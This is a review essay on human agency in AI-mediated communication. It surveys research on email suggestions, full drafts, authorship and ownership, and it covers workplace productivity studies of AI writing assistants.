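# Human agency in AI-mediated communication: the benefits and costs of keeping people in control of their messages

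## What AI-mediated communication is, and what agency means in it

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system changes, adds to or writes messages for one of them. Examples include a phrase suggested by an email program, a chatbot draft pasted into a letter of complaint, and machine translation between a tenant and a landlord who don't share a language. Researchers in communication and in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) ask how much of such a message is still the person's own doing, and what the drawbacks are of keeping it that way.

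An employee might get an email from a colleague, copied to their manager, asking why a report is late. It is late partly because the colleague sent his own figures late. In her reply, she has to decide how much to apologise and whether to mention his delay in front of the manager.

With a spelling check she decides all of this herself, and the software corrects only her spelling. If she types "I'm sorry" and the program suggests "for the delay, which was an oversight on my part", she can ignore the words, accept them or change them. But they appear just as she is working out what she is sorry for, and accepting them takes one keystroke. If the software writes the whole reply, she reviews the message instead of composing it. She may have asked only for something polite that promises the report by Thursday, so she has to decide whether to keep the apology the draft added and whether to mention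 the figures it left out. An agent with access to her mailbox could answer while she sits in a meeting. She would have made her decisions earlier, when she switched the agent on and gave it instructions, and she may not have been thinking about late reports then. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, described much the same sequence but placed the last step, which is now in use, in the future.

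### The definition and its dimensions

The usual definition of AI-mediated communication comes from *AI-Mediated Communication*, a 2020 article by Hancock, Naaman and Levy. It covers communication between people, carried by technology, in which software "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve that communicator's goals. This excludes a chat with Siri or Alexa, since those assistants don't represent another person. Because the definition is limited to software that works on messages, it also excludes the algorithms that rank a news feed or filter mail. Those algorithms also affect who hears what from whom, but Hancock and colleagues thought a field that included them would be too large to be useful. The definition does include a bot that a candidate for office uses to talk with many voters at once, because the bot stands in for the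 candidate.

Later papers often shorten this definition. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) uses the term for interactions where AI systems take part in producing or transforming human messages. This version is handier, but it omits "on behalf of", the words that raise the question of agency. Older theories of computer-mediated communication assumed that a message expressed its sender's goals and that the receiver would read it that way. When software acts for the sender, she becomes what economists call a principal, someone who has given an agent some authority and must worry whether it will do what she would want. Hancock described this worry to Stanford HAI, saying that an assistant is supposed to work for its user but may serve a conflicting interest if it belongs to Google.

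Hancock and colleagues sort systems along several dimensions, of which two matter most here. *Magnitude* is the extent of the changes the AI makes, from correcting a spelling to writing an entire message. *Autonomy* is the degree to which it can work on messages without the sender's supervision. The two can vary independently, although both rise together in the example of the late report. A system that writes a full draft for the sender to approve has a large magnitude and little autonomy, while autocorrect can make tiny changes without asking. *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* (2025) combines the two dimensions to get four kinds of system, then explores the kind that is high in both, using software that heavily transforms chat messages without the sender checking them.

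The distinction matters in practice because a designer who wants to give the employee more say can either make the suggestions smaller or add an approval step, and there is no reason to expect the same result from both. Magnitude is also limited as a measure because it tracks how much text changes, not how important the change is. "An oversight on my part" is only five words long, but it may be the most consequential phrase in the email for the employee.

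The remaining dimensions are the medium, the AI's role and the optimization goal. The medium can be text, audio or video, and the article also mentions whether the exchange happens live. In most cases the AI's role is to help the sender, but a tool that estimates whether the sender is lying helps the receiver. The optimization goal is the effect the system is meant to produce, such as making the sender appear trustworthy, attractive or dominant. This goal may differ from the sender's. According to Stanford HAI, researchers at Cornell found that Gmail's suggested replies tend to be positive, so a person who wants to be cool towards a colleague may get warm suggestions.

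### Influence, feeling, ownership and byline

Suppose the employee takes the full draft, changes two words, signs it and sends it. Whether she was "in control" depends on which of four meanings the phrase has.

*Actual influence* is whether the email would have come out differently if the writer had wanted to say something else. Her *sense of agency* is the feeling of being in control while producing it. *Psychological ownership* is her feeling that the text is hers, regardless of who legally owns it. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) traces this feeling to perceived control over a thing, close knowledge of it and investment of oneself in it. *Declared authorship* is whom she names as the author when she is asked or when she signs. The research literature does not always separate these concepts. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), a review, defines ownership as a feeling of personal investment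 in a text together with its attribution, so the term covers both a feeling and who gets credit.

Experiments show that people can feel agency over things they did not cause. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies in which electrical stimulation moved a person's muscles before the person could respond to an event. People felt more agency when the stimulation was slightly delayed, even though the machine still moved them before they could move themselves. In writing tools, control sliders that did nothing have also raised writers' sense of control.

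The other gaps appear in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), which had 30 people each produce four postcards from an imagined trip to New York. Participants wrote one card unaided, edited up to 30 words of a text by OpenAI's language model GPT-3 for another, chose one of three GPT-3 texts for a third, and were given a GPT-3 text for the fourth. They felt more in control when they could edit the text than when they chose or received one. But editing did not reliably increase ownership. On the question of whom the text should belong to, all three AI methods scored well below unaided writing and did not differ from one another. With only 30 people, the study could have missed a modest difference.

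Participants then posted the cards on a blog-style website with an empty field for the author. Most had judged that the AI texts belonged to the AI, yet for each of the three methods only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI in that field, and most signed with their own names. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI Ghostwriter Effect. In a second study, with 96 people, the correlation between feeling that a text belonged to the AI and naming the AI as an author was .24. That accounts for about six per cent of the variation, so people's feelings of ownership hardly predicted whether they named the AI. The stakes were low, since participants had not taken the trip and no friend would receive the card. Draxler and colleagues suspect that real recipients would make people even less willing to credit the AI.

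### Bandura's account: resources and proxies

Much of the work on agency in AI-mediated communication starts from the psychologist Albert Bandura. *Agency*, a short statement of his theory, describes agency as people's capacity to affect their own functioning and how events turn out through their actions. It has four components: forming intentions and plans, anticipating likely outcomes, checking what one is doing against one's own standards, and reflecting on whether one is capable of the task and whether it is worth doing. None of these requires typing, so even before she writes anything, the employee is exercising agency in Bandura's sense when she reads the draft and thinks that it concedes too much.

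A person's agency depends on her resources. Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (this is Cartor Hancock, not Jeffrey), build on this part of the theory. To act towards a goal, a person needs access to knowledge and materials, and someone who lacks them either lets circumstances decide or turns to others who have them. They study people who use machine translation to hold a conversation in a second language. A person in this position often has enough passive vocabulary to notice that a translated sentence is wrong, but too little active vocabulary to fix it. An editing box lets her change the sentence, but she may not have the words to do so. The theory therefore predicts that the same interface will give different people different amounts of agency.

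Bandura calls it *proxy agency* when a person gets someone else, who has the means, to act for her and secure the outcome she wants. Xiao and colleagues quote his warning that this puts the person in "a vulnerable position resting on the competencies and favors of others". They conclude that good tools should let people monitor, evaluate and influence what an AI produces, rather than have the AI act in their place.

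That conclusion is stricter than the theory behind it. *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency* (Bandura, 2018) holds that everyday life requires a blend of acting individually, through proxies and collectively. On Bandura's account, a person who has a lawyer write a difficult letter still exercises agency by influencing the lawyer. With an AI system, then, her agency depends on whether she can direct it, find out what it did and correct it. She might keep her agency if an AI agent answers the colleague on her clear instructions and shows her the reply. If it sends a reply she neither foresaw nor ever sees, she would not, even if the reply is good.

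Bandura's proxies, however, were other people, and he described the arrangement as socially mediated. A client can question a lawyer, and the lawyer answers for mistakes. It is much less clear who answers for an AI assistant's mistakes, as Stanford HAI noted. Researchers in this field have reasonably extended the idea of a proxy to software, but that extension is not part of Bandura's theory.

### Acting from one's own values

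For Bandura, agency means making things happen. Rival accounts define it by whether the person endorses the result. The best guide to both views is Bennett and colleagues' review of 161 HCI papers on human agency and autonomy, published from 1990 to 2022. Only 58 of the papers explicitly defined their terms, and many used "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably.

Nearly all the papers dealt with causation, in the form of *execution*, *decision*, or often both. Execution (122 papers) is direct involvement in carrying out a task, and decision (99 papers) is making the choices. About a third of the papers also dealt with the person's identity. Forty-one discussed *self-congruence*, meaning that an outcome fits the person's values and goals, whether or not the person helped cause it. Another 24 discussed *self-construction*, meaning how a technology affects those values and goals.

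The idea of self-congruence draws most on self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation that treats autonomy as a basic human need. In this theory, people are autonomous when they experience their actions as willing and self-endorsed. Having options is secondary because it only makes people more likely to find something to do that they endorse.

The two families can lead to opposite conclusions about the same email. If a draft apologises for exactly the employee's share of the delay and mentions the figures tactfully, as she would have wished, the message is thoroughly congruent with her values, even though she executed nothing and decided little. If she instead types every word herself but takes all the blame because the manager is watching, she has executed the whole email without believing what it says.

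Self-congruence explains why people can hand over wording without feeling diminished, which is hard to explain with the causal accounts. But self-congruence alone is too easily satisfied, because a message could match the employee's views through a lucky guess by the software, or because the software had first nudged her views towards its own. The second possibility is why self-construction belongs in the discussion. Bennett and colleagues raise a related danger, that a company can offer people the *feeling* of autonomy to justify reducing their actual choice or control. For messages, it makes sense to require both causal influence and self-congruence. Agency is then the capacity to influence what one's messages say and do, in line with one's own goals.

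Whether people gain or lose control can also depend on the period measured. Some papers in the review report apparent paradoxes in which people gave up control in the short run to gain it in the long run, for example by blocking their own access to distracting websites. An employee who lets software handle an hour of routine mail so that she can finish a late report is making the same kind of trade, but a study that measured only that hour would record a loss of control.

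### Measuring agency, workload and productivity

Actual influence is the hardest of these to observe, and researchers mostly estimate it from logs. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recorded how often people inserted, deleted or replaced text, how long they took, and what fraction of the words in the final draft came from accepted suggestions. That fraction, which runs from 0 to 1, measures *AI reliance*. It shows where the words came from but little about who determined the message. For example, deleting "on my part" would barely change the employee's reliance score but would change the meaning of her email a good deal.

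Many studies of the sense of agency borrow from *The Sense of Agency Scale* (Tapal, Oren and colleagues, 2017), which measures a person's general belief in their own agency, apart from any situation. People rate statements such as "I am in full control of what I do" from 1 to 7. When the researchers repeated the test after two months, the two sets of scores correlated at .78 for the positive items and .74 for the negative ones. That stability suits a measure of a lasting belief, but a study that compares two interfaces needs a score that can change within half an hour, so researchers rewrite the items for the task. Xiao and colleagues asked people to rate "I was in control of what my messages would convey to my partner", and gave the partner a matching statement. Writers who could edit their translations rated their own agency clearly higher than writers who could only label the translations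 as good or bad, but the partners' ratings showed no reliable difference.

Psychologists also measure the sense of agency indirectly. In *intentional binding*, people perceive the interval between their voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was, and experimenters treat the size of the difference as a sign of felt agency. Tapal and colleagues report that such measures often fail to correlate with what people say when asked directly. One explanation is that people have a feeling of agency, which comes largely from the motor system, and a separate judgment of agency, which draws on beliefs. A questionnaire after the task would measure the judgment. To get closer to the experience of writing, Hannah Mieczkowski and Jeffrey Hancock had people think aloud while they wrote with AI.

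A standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. According to NASA, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the overall score is a weighted average of these ratings. The index has separate scales because people mean different things by "workload". Writing studies tend to use only some of the scales. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), on AI help with essays, used four and analysed each separately, while Xiao and colleagues averaged theirs. "NASA-TLX workload" may therefore mean rather different things in two papers, and an average can hide that a tool reduces effort but adds frustration.

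*Communication productivity* is what an exchange achieves for the time and effort put into it, including how well the two sides understand each other. If the employee replies instantly but takes the blame for everything and sets off three more emails, the reply was not productive. Xiao and colleagues had pairs discuss housing for an immigrant family. They counted the separate pieces of information each pair raised (breadth) and the average number of follow-up messages on each piece (depth). Afterwards, each partner ranked the same five considerations by their importance to the family. The researchers compared the two rankings using Rank-Biased Overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists. A pair can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

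A single rating such as "I wrote this" is hard to interpret. A person might agree because she typed the words, had the ideas, feels attached to the result or is willing to answer for it. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) separates some of these by asking what the writer contributed to the core ideas, the organisation and the wording, then asking the same about the AI. But it averages the answers into one score for each, which loses much of the benefit of asking separately. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) uses separate sliders between "Me" and "AI" for ownership, control and who took the lead, alongside longer questionnaires.

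A questionnaire item can also measure something other than what was intended. *Who Thinks First?* measures ownership by agreement with "I would feel comfortable publishing this essay under my name". Judging by the postcard study, this item seems to measure willingness to sign, since people there were often willing to sign texts that they did not feel were theirs. Draxler and colleagues relied on a single slider for ownership and acknowledge that no established method exists. Some of their participants rated even the postcard they had written unaided as more the AI's than their own, perhaps because they had reused phrases from the AI texts or had answered carelessly.

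The answer format can also affect whom people name as the author. In the first postcard study, seven of the 30 people who received a finished AI text named the AI in a blank author field. In the second, people also received a finished text but picked the author from a list that included "AI" and "GPT-3", and about 70 per cent named it. The second study used different people and a somewhat different procedure, so the list may not explain the whole increase. Still, the gap is larger than many of the differences between writing tools that such questions are meant to detect.

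## Suggested sentences or whole drafts: how the size of a suggestion trades control for speed

Writing a message usually means planning what to cover, drafting it and then editing the draft. Suggestions of different sizes replace different parts of this work. A person who taps a ready-made short reply does no drafting or editing, and plans only by picking from a list. If she accepts a suggested end to a sentence, she still decides what the message will cover and writes part of the draft herself. If she accepts a full draft, she only has to edit it.

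Two Gmail features made smaller suggestions familiar. Google's engineers described Smart Reply, which offers a few short answers to an incoming email, in 2016, and Smart Compose, which offers to finish the sentence the user is typing, in 2019. Wenker's *Who Wrote this?* (2023) recounts how Google restricted what these features could suggest. Early versions of Smart Reply proposed "I love you" so often that the company filtered out emotional statements. The system also adds a negative answer if the top three include a positive one but no negative one. In testing, Smart Compose suggested "him" when people wrote about meeting an investor and "her" when they wrote about a nurse, so the developers removed all suggestions with gendered pronouns.

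These restrictions are sensible, but they mean Google has done some of the planning. The employee with the late report might find "Sorry, I'll send it today" among her short replies, but probably not "I was waiting for your figures", because the software has no information about the figures.

### An experiment with constituents' emails

Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, compared the two larger sizes. They had 120 people act as staff in a legislator's office and answer three emails from constituents. The emails came from real open letters, averaging about 97 words, on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. Forty people wrote unaided. Another 40 could type "@" to open a menu of five suggested sentences, which either continued their text or answered a sentence they had highlighted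 in the letter. The last 40 could press a "Generate" button to get a complete reply in the editor, which they could change or send. GPT-3 produced both kinds of suggestion.

| | Unaided | Sentence suggestions | Full drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time for three emails | 16.40 min | 15.77 min | 8.53 min |
| Writer's own share of the text | 100% | about 49% | about 24% |
| Mean length of a reply | 115.8 words | 90.5 words | 88.0 words |
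| Readers' rating of helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Full drafts cut reply time almost in half, while the small saving with sentence suggestions could easily be due to chance. People who got drafts mostly kept them. They sent 25.8 per cent without changing a word, and they deleted the draft and started again in only two of 120 replies. People with sentence suggestions were choosier. They requested between six and seven menus per email and accepted about one suggestion for every two menus. They accepted 60.5 per cent of the suggestions they requested by highlighting part of the letter, against 36.7 per cent of those that merely continued their text, so first showing the software what they wanted to answer seems to have helped.

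The people with sentence suggestions also agreed more strongly with the statement "I wrote the emails", which is how Fu and colleagues measured agency. A low score may only mean that people typed less, since everyone who received a draft could rewrite all of it. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) likewise said that short suggestions added to their sense of control because they had to do more of the writing themselves. Despite their lower agency scores, the people with drafts were more satisfied with the help. They were keen to use such a system for their own email, but less comfortable with their legislator using it to answer them.

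Fu and colleagues asked 1,000 other people whether each reply was "helpful and reasonable". Replies that began as drafts did best, and they stayed ahead of replies written with sentence suggestions even when a label disclosed the AI's role. Edited drafts scored 0.69, drafts that nobody had edited scored 0.62, and the stock auto-replies that legislators' offices send scored 0.24. Fu and colleagues report no test of the difference between edited and unedited drafts, and some of it may come from people pressing "Generate" again when they disliked a draft. But it suggests that the writers' few minutes of work improved the replies, even though GPT-3 wrote three quarters of the words.

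The ratings are limited because the readers had not sent the letters and no real legislator had to stand by the answers. Readers could find a reply helpful even if it promised something the office wouldn't do.

### Why the sentence suggestions saved no time

The time people spent choosing from the menu of suggestions explains most of this result. When Fu and colleagues subtracted that time, the sentence group's average fell from 15.77 minutes to 11.93. Each person opened roughly 20 menus across the three emails, so the nearly four minutes of choosing works out to about 12 seconds per menu.

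The number of options explains only part of this. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition*, studied menus of four-word phrases in email and estimated that each phrase beyond the first slowed the writer by 0.61 seconds, so four extra options would add about two and a half seconds. But the suggestions in the legislative study were several times longer and harder to judge. If the employee types "I'm sorry" and sees five ways to continue, each may imply something different about whose fault the delay was, so she has to compare what they imply as well as how they sound.

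Much of this reading was wasted, since people rejected about half of the suggestions they saw. The software cut suggestions off at 20 tokens (roughly 15 words), sometimes in the middle of an idea, and one participant complained that most began with "I agree!" The writers also still had to plan the whole reply. Their replies were shorter than the unaided ones, so the comparison is worse per word. Dividing the average times by the average lengths gives about 3.5 seconds per word with sentence suggestions, 2.8 unaided and 1.9 with drafts. This rough calculation gives no sign that sentence suggestions made anyone faster.

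A writer using sentence suggestions can save time by reading less of each one. One participant in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began accepting them with Tab "without reading the entire sentence". Someone who writes this way ends up with something like a full draft from the assistant, but without having seen its overall plan before accepting it.

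### Whether size is really the cause

The two kinds of help in the legislative study differed in more than size. GPT-3 received the constituent's whole email when it wrote a draft, but only the last 30 tokens when it continued someone's text. The number of options also differed, with five for one group and one for the other. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence group might have done badly because its suggestions were poor.

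Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an experiment that removes most of these differences. Each of 131 people wrote three argumentative essays of at least 250 words, one unaided, one with suggested sentences and one with suggested paragraphs. In both AI conditions, pressing Tab displayed up to five suggestions, which GPT-3 generated from the essay question and everything the person had written so far. The two conditions differed only in the maximum length of a suggestion, which was 30 tokens for sentences and 150 for paragraphs.

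Paragraph suggestions raised writing speed by somewhat less than a fifth, while sentence suggestions made no reliable difference. On a 20-point scale, people's sense of ownership fell by 3.7 points with sentences and 5.7 with paragraphs. So longer suggestions seem to bring more speed and less ownership, even when the number of options and the context stay the same. The gain in speed was much smaller than in the legislative study, though. One reason is that essays and emails are different tasks. Another is likely that writers who accept a paragraph still have to plan the next one, which they don't have to do with a complete reply.

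Dhillon and colleagues also had raters score the essays on a seven-point scale. Paragraph suggestions raised quality by 0.18 points, while sentence suggestions lowered it by 0.29. The researchers suspect that people lost track of their argument while switching between composing and judging isolated sentences. Workload scores barely changed, and people were less satisfied with both kinds of help than with writing alone.

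Sentence suggestions leave writers with more control than full drafts do, but they are slower. Compared with people who wrote without AI, those who used sentence suggestions lost some ownership and gained almost nothing in either GPT-3 experiment, apart from slightly fewer grammatical errors in the emails. A writer who cares most about control would do better to leave the suggestions off.

### Results with newer models

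GPT-3 is long out of date, and it isn't clear whether better models would improve sentence suggestions or whole drafts more. With a better model, people would less often find nothing usable in a menu of suggested sentences, but they would also have less editing to do on a full draft. Nobody appears to have repeated the legislative experiment with a current model, though several later studies test parts of it with models that are newer than GPT-3 but no longer the best available.

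In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025), twelve people in Japan answered formal emails with and without help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They wrote some replies unaided. For others, they wrote an instruction and received a full draft. For the rest, they used ResQ, a system that turned the incoming email into multiple-choice questions, such as whether the person would accept a committee role, and wrote a full draft from the answers. ResQ was the most efficient method and gave the lowest workload, and outside raters judged its emails better than the unaided ones. But it also gave people the weakest sense of agency and control.

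That pattern looks like the earlier one, but both AI methods here produced whole drafts, so the size of the suggestion can't explain why ResQ scored lower than the written instruction. The more likely reason is that people have to work out what they want to say before they see any text when they write an instruction, whereas ResQ had already picked out the points to answer. One participant said of ResQ, "I barely thought about the counterpart".

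When eight people used ResQ on their own email for five days, three felt less agency and control. One described a change "from that of an author to that of an editor". The other five noticed no loss, and explained that they had checked the content carefully or replaced words they wouldn't normally use. The efficiency result also needs some caution, because Miura and colleagues measured it as characters of finished text per second. A wordy draft scores well on that measure even if the recipient would have preferred a shorter one.

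Full drafts do not always save time. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, asked ten people to answer the same three hateful comments twice, first unaided and then with a tool built on Meta's Llama 3.3. The tool required them to enter their own ideas first, then showed three complete replies to choose from and edit. The researchers had expected the tool to save time, but the average time per reply rose from 2.52 minutes to 3.88. The extra time may have been worth it, because other participants rated the assisted replies higher on all five qualities they judged, with the largest difference in empathy.

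The study had only ten participants, and all of them used the tool second, so its result is weak evidence. But the result makes sense, because a reply that takes two and a half minutes leaves little time to save, and the tool also required people to explain their view and compare three texts. A draft saves time only if instructing the software and checking the draft take less time than writing the message would have.

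Sentence completions from a newer model still seem to have their old drawbacks. In the gratitude-writing study *Supporting Without Taking Over*, GPT-4o suggested how to continue a person's text when they paused for about a second. Some participants said this interrupted them, and those who accepted more suggestions found the tool more usable but felt less in control. The study had no group writing unaided or with full drafts, so it can't show whether better completions now save time.

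### Combining both sizes on a phone

Most email tools let people either regenerate a whole draft or edit individual words, as *PersonaMail* (2026) points out. In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025) built a mobile email system that works between these two levels. When the user taps a sentence in the incoming email, a box opens beneath it where she can type an answer, type a few keywords to steer the AI, or pick from six suggested answers (two that accept, two that decline and two that are neutral). The next screen joins her answers together. She can edit them herself or press "Improve" to have the AI propose a finished email, with its changes marked for her to accept or discard. Every use of AI is optional. The suggestions also draw on the whole incoming email and her earlier answers, which the continuations in the legislative study did not.

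The researchers had 126 people answer nine emails on their own phones: three with this system, three with a tool that wrote a full reply from an optional instruction, and three without AI. A small model, Llama 3 8B, produced the text. An email took 3.20 minutes on average without AI, 2.95 with the combined system and 2.03 with full replies. Only the full replies were reliably faster than writing without AI. The combined system cut keystrokes almost in half, from 322 to 175, but saved hardly any time, so typing was not the main thing slowing people down, even on a phone.

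After each email, participants rated the statement "I was in control of the content of my reply". They gave both AI systems lower scores than unaided writing, with no reliable difference between the two. When Zindulka and colleagues asked for a favourite, 62 people chose full replies, 55 chose the combined system and only five chose writing without AI. Those who preferred the combined system were much more likely to mention control as a reason. They seem to have valued having the choice, even though their ratings after each email did not show more control.

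The study also measured how much people actually influenced their replies, which few others do. Before each email, participants read a briefing on what their reply had to convey, such as that they were unavailable on a certain date. The AI did not see the briefing, so the information could reach the reply only through the person. A key point was missing from 13 per cent of the unaided replies, 18 per cent of those written with the full-reply tool and 23 per cent of those written with the combined system. When people let the AI write the whole message without their input, 49 per cent of the replies lacked a key point.

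So the system that gave people the most opportunities to steer the text produced the replies that most often failed to say what the writer was supposed to say. Controls give people more influence over a message only if they use them, and Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people are tempted to accept text that appears as soon as they tap a sentence. Their logs support this, since about 80 per cent of the accepted sentences came without any typed guidance, and people left 92 per cent of them unedited. These rates may well be lower for an employee whose manager will read the email, because paid participants have a reason to hurry and a wrong date has no consequences for them.

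The software also affected how much people wrote. On the phone, full replies averaged 536 characters, compared with 303 without AI, but in the legislative study the AI-assisted replies were shorter than the unaided ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that people anchor on the length of the draft, which averaged 74 words in their study. If so, the length of the model's drafts partly determines the length of the message, and a long message takes the recipient more time to read, which offsets some of the time the sender saved.

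### Short replies under time pressure

People often use suggestions because they are in a hurry, which could also make them accept whatever the software offers. Wenker includes this possibility in a theory of "loss of agency", which covers decisions that pass to software without the user controlling the transfer. Someone who replies more warmly because the suggested replies were warm has lost agency in this sense, whereas someone who buys an alarm clock that works out the best time to wake her has knowingly handed over the decision. Wenker attributes such losses to time pressure, to human weaknesses such as complacency, and to priming, in which a suggestion affects what seems appropriate without the person realising it.

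To test this, Wenker had 346 employees of two companies in Germany answer twelve business emails. One group chose from three short replies that employees had written. A second group saw replies suggested by an email provider's AI, and a third saw the same AI replies but had only a few seconds to respond. Everyone could type their own answer instead. Software scored how positive each reply was, from −1 to +1.

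The AI's suggestions were more positive than the human ones (0.55 against 0.36), and so were the replies that people sent (0.58 against 0.47). With the time limit, the average rose to 0.64. Wenker treats positivity as a stand-in for agency and concludes that the AI suggestions reduced agency and time pressure reduced it further.

The stand-in is weak, however. More than four in five answers in every group were suggestions that people had simply accepted, so warmer suggestions will produce warmer replies even if nobody's intentions have changed. The experiment shows that the suggestions on offer affected the messages, but it can't show that people sent something they would not have wanted to send, because no group answered without suggestions and nobody recorded what participants had meant to say.

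The acceptance rates also fit poorly with the idea that people lose agency under time pressure. People with only a few seconds accepted 83.0 per cent of the AI's suggestions, compared with 87.4 per cent for people with no limit. The drop was much larger for two emails that asked more than one thing, from 69.6 to 54.0 per cent when both questions were direct and from 90.9 to 72.9 per cent when the second was indirect. Hurried people accepted suggestions that fitted about as often as the others did, but when one didn't fit, they typed their own answer instead of spending time on it. Wenker sees this as resistance. One employee said in an interview, "I refuse to send half-correct answers", however little time there was.

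Some participants went further and typed a suggested reply word for word into the box meant for their own answers. Wenker sees this as a deliberate attempt to counteract the loss of agency. Typing the reply restored their part in carrying out the task, but the recipient would have received the same message either way.

Hurried people may have rejected bad short replies so readily because a few words are easy to check. They can see at a glance that "Yes, I did" doesn't answer two questions. If a full draft answers only one of them in fluent, polite paragraphs, the writer has to compare it with the incoming email to notice that the other is missing. The phone study suggests that many people skip that check when nothing depends on it. If this is right, large suggestions weaken control partly by making mistakes harder to spot, and using a draft to save time is safest when the writer already knows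 what the message has to say.

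## How much AI assistance saves in workplace communication

Laboratory experiments can show how quickly people answer an assigned email. In the legislative study, for example, full drafts nearly halved reply times. But these experiments don't measure what happens after the reply. At work, a poor answer can lead to another question that takes someone time to handle. Field studies, in which people use the software in their own jobs for weeks or months, capture some of these effects. They mostly find smaller savings, and they differ in what they count as completed work.

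### Suggested replies in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study, followed 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software. Mainly in autumn 2020 and winter 2021, the company gave about 1,600 of them a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during the chat. Only the workers saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore. The tool's developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers.

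Workers resolved an average of 1.97 problems per hour before they had the tool, which raised this by 0.30, or 15 per cent. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from an average of 43, and workers handled more of them at once. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same. So most of the gain came from solving the same kinds of problems faster.

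Managers decided who got the tool and when, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each worker's change with the change among workers who didn't have it yet. A pilot with about 50 workers, half of them randomly chosen to get the tool, gave similar results.

The gains were largest for less skilled and less experienced workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 per cent more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the best workers' habits to the others. They think the best workers had little to learn from it and may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of thinking of better replies.

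Some of the benefit lasted during software outages. Workers who had usually followed the suggestions still finished chats faster than before they got the tool, and this effect grew with months of use. Workers who had often ignored the suggestions showed no improvement. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, but they suggest that some workers learned from the tool as well as saving time with it.

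*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that checked whether customers' problems stayed solved. It covered 5,940 support workers with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen half saw AI-written diagnoses and solutions at the start of each chat. They could send a suggestion with one click, revise it first or ignore it.

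Access to the tool shortened the average chat by 1.1 per cent, or about six seconds. Workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that always using them would shorten chats by 4.2 per cent compared with never using them. Customers' ratings also rose slightly. But the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days hardly changed, at almost four in ten. The researchers point out that Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer stayed the same. A well-worded reply doesn't help much if the customer wants a refund that the worker has no authority to give.

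Here too, the best workers did worse with the tool. Among the fifth of workers with the highest earlier ratings, access to the tool lowered ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more of their customers returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues suspect that the tool disrupted these workers' routines, because those who used it replied more slowly later in the chat and seemed to spend longer in other customers' chats.

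The lowest-rated fifth of workers gained 0.81 points, about 19 times the average effect of 0.042, although they used the tool less than one and a half times as often as the average worker. Some of this difference may be chance, since people with unusually low or high ratings one month tend to move back towards the average the next. That the lowest-rated workers gain more is easier to believe than the size of the difference, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same pattern at another company and saw no strong sign that this drift caused it.

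### An assistant in office software

Customer support is unusual because the same questions recur. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of office jobs. Microsoft, which employs three of the four authors, worked with 66 large firms and 7,137 of their employees. For six months, a random half had access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. In email, Copilot could summarise long exchanges, point out messages that needed an answer and draft replies.

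Participants in the experiment by Dillon and colleagues had been spending an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. For people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31 per cent. They get this figure by attributing the whole difference between people with and without access to those who became regular users because they had access. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high.

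With Copilot, people replied to about as many email conversations as before, roughly 14 a week, and didn't reply reliably faster. They spent as long in meetings and completed about as many documents. Dillon and colleagues conclude that people changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they dealt with their inbox, but not those that needed colleagues to change too. Half of the participants worked in teams where fewer than about 12 per cent of their close colleagues had Copilot, so the study can't show what happens to email when nearly everyone has an assistant.

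The researchers counted a person as working on email from the moment she opened a message until 15 minutes passed without her opening another. Someone who glanced at a new message every ten minutes while writing a report would be recorded as spending the whole time on email. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, which may have reduced the recorded time by more than the actual time. In an earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues found a much smaller saving for reading alone, half an hour per week.

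The researchers also didn't see what anyone wrote. An employee who reads a summary of a long exchange saves time even if she writes her own answer. Nobody can tell how much of the 1.3 hours came from summaries rather than drafts, so the figure doesn't show how much time people would lose by writing their own messages.

### Where the saved time goes

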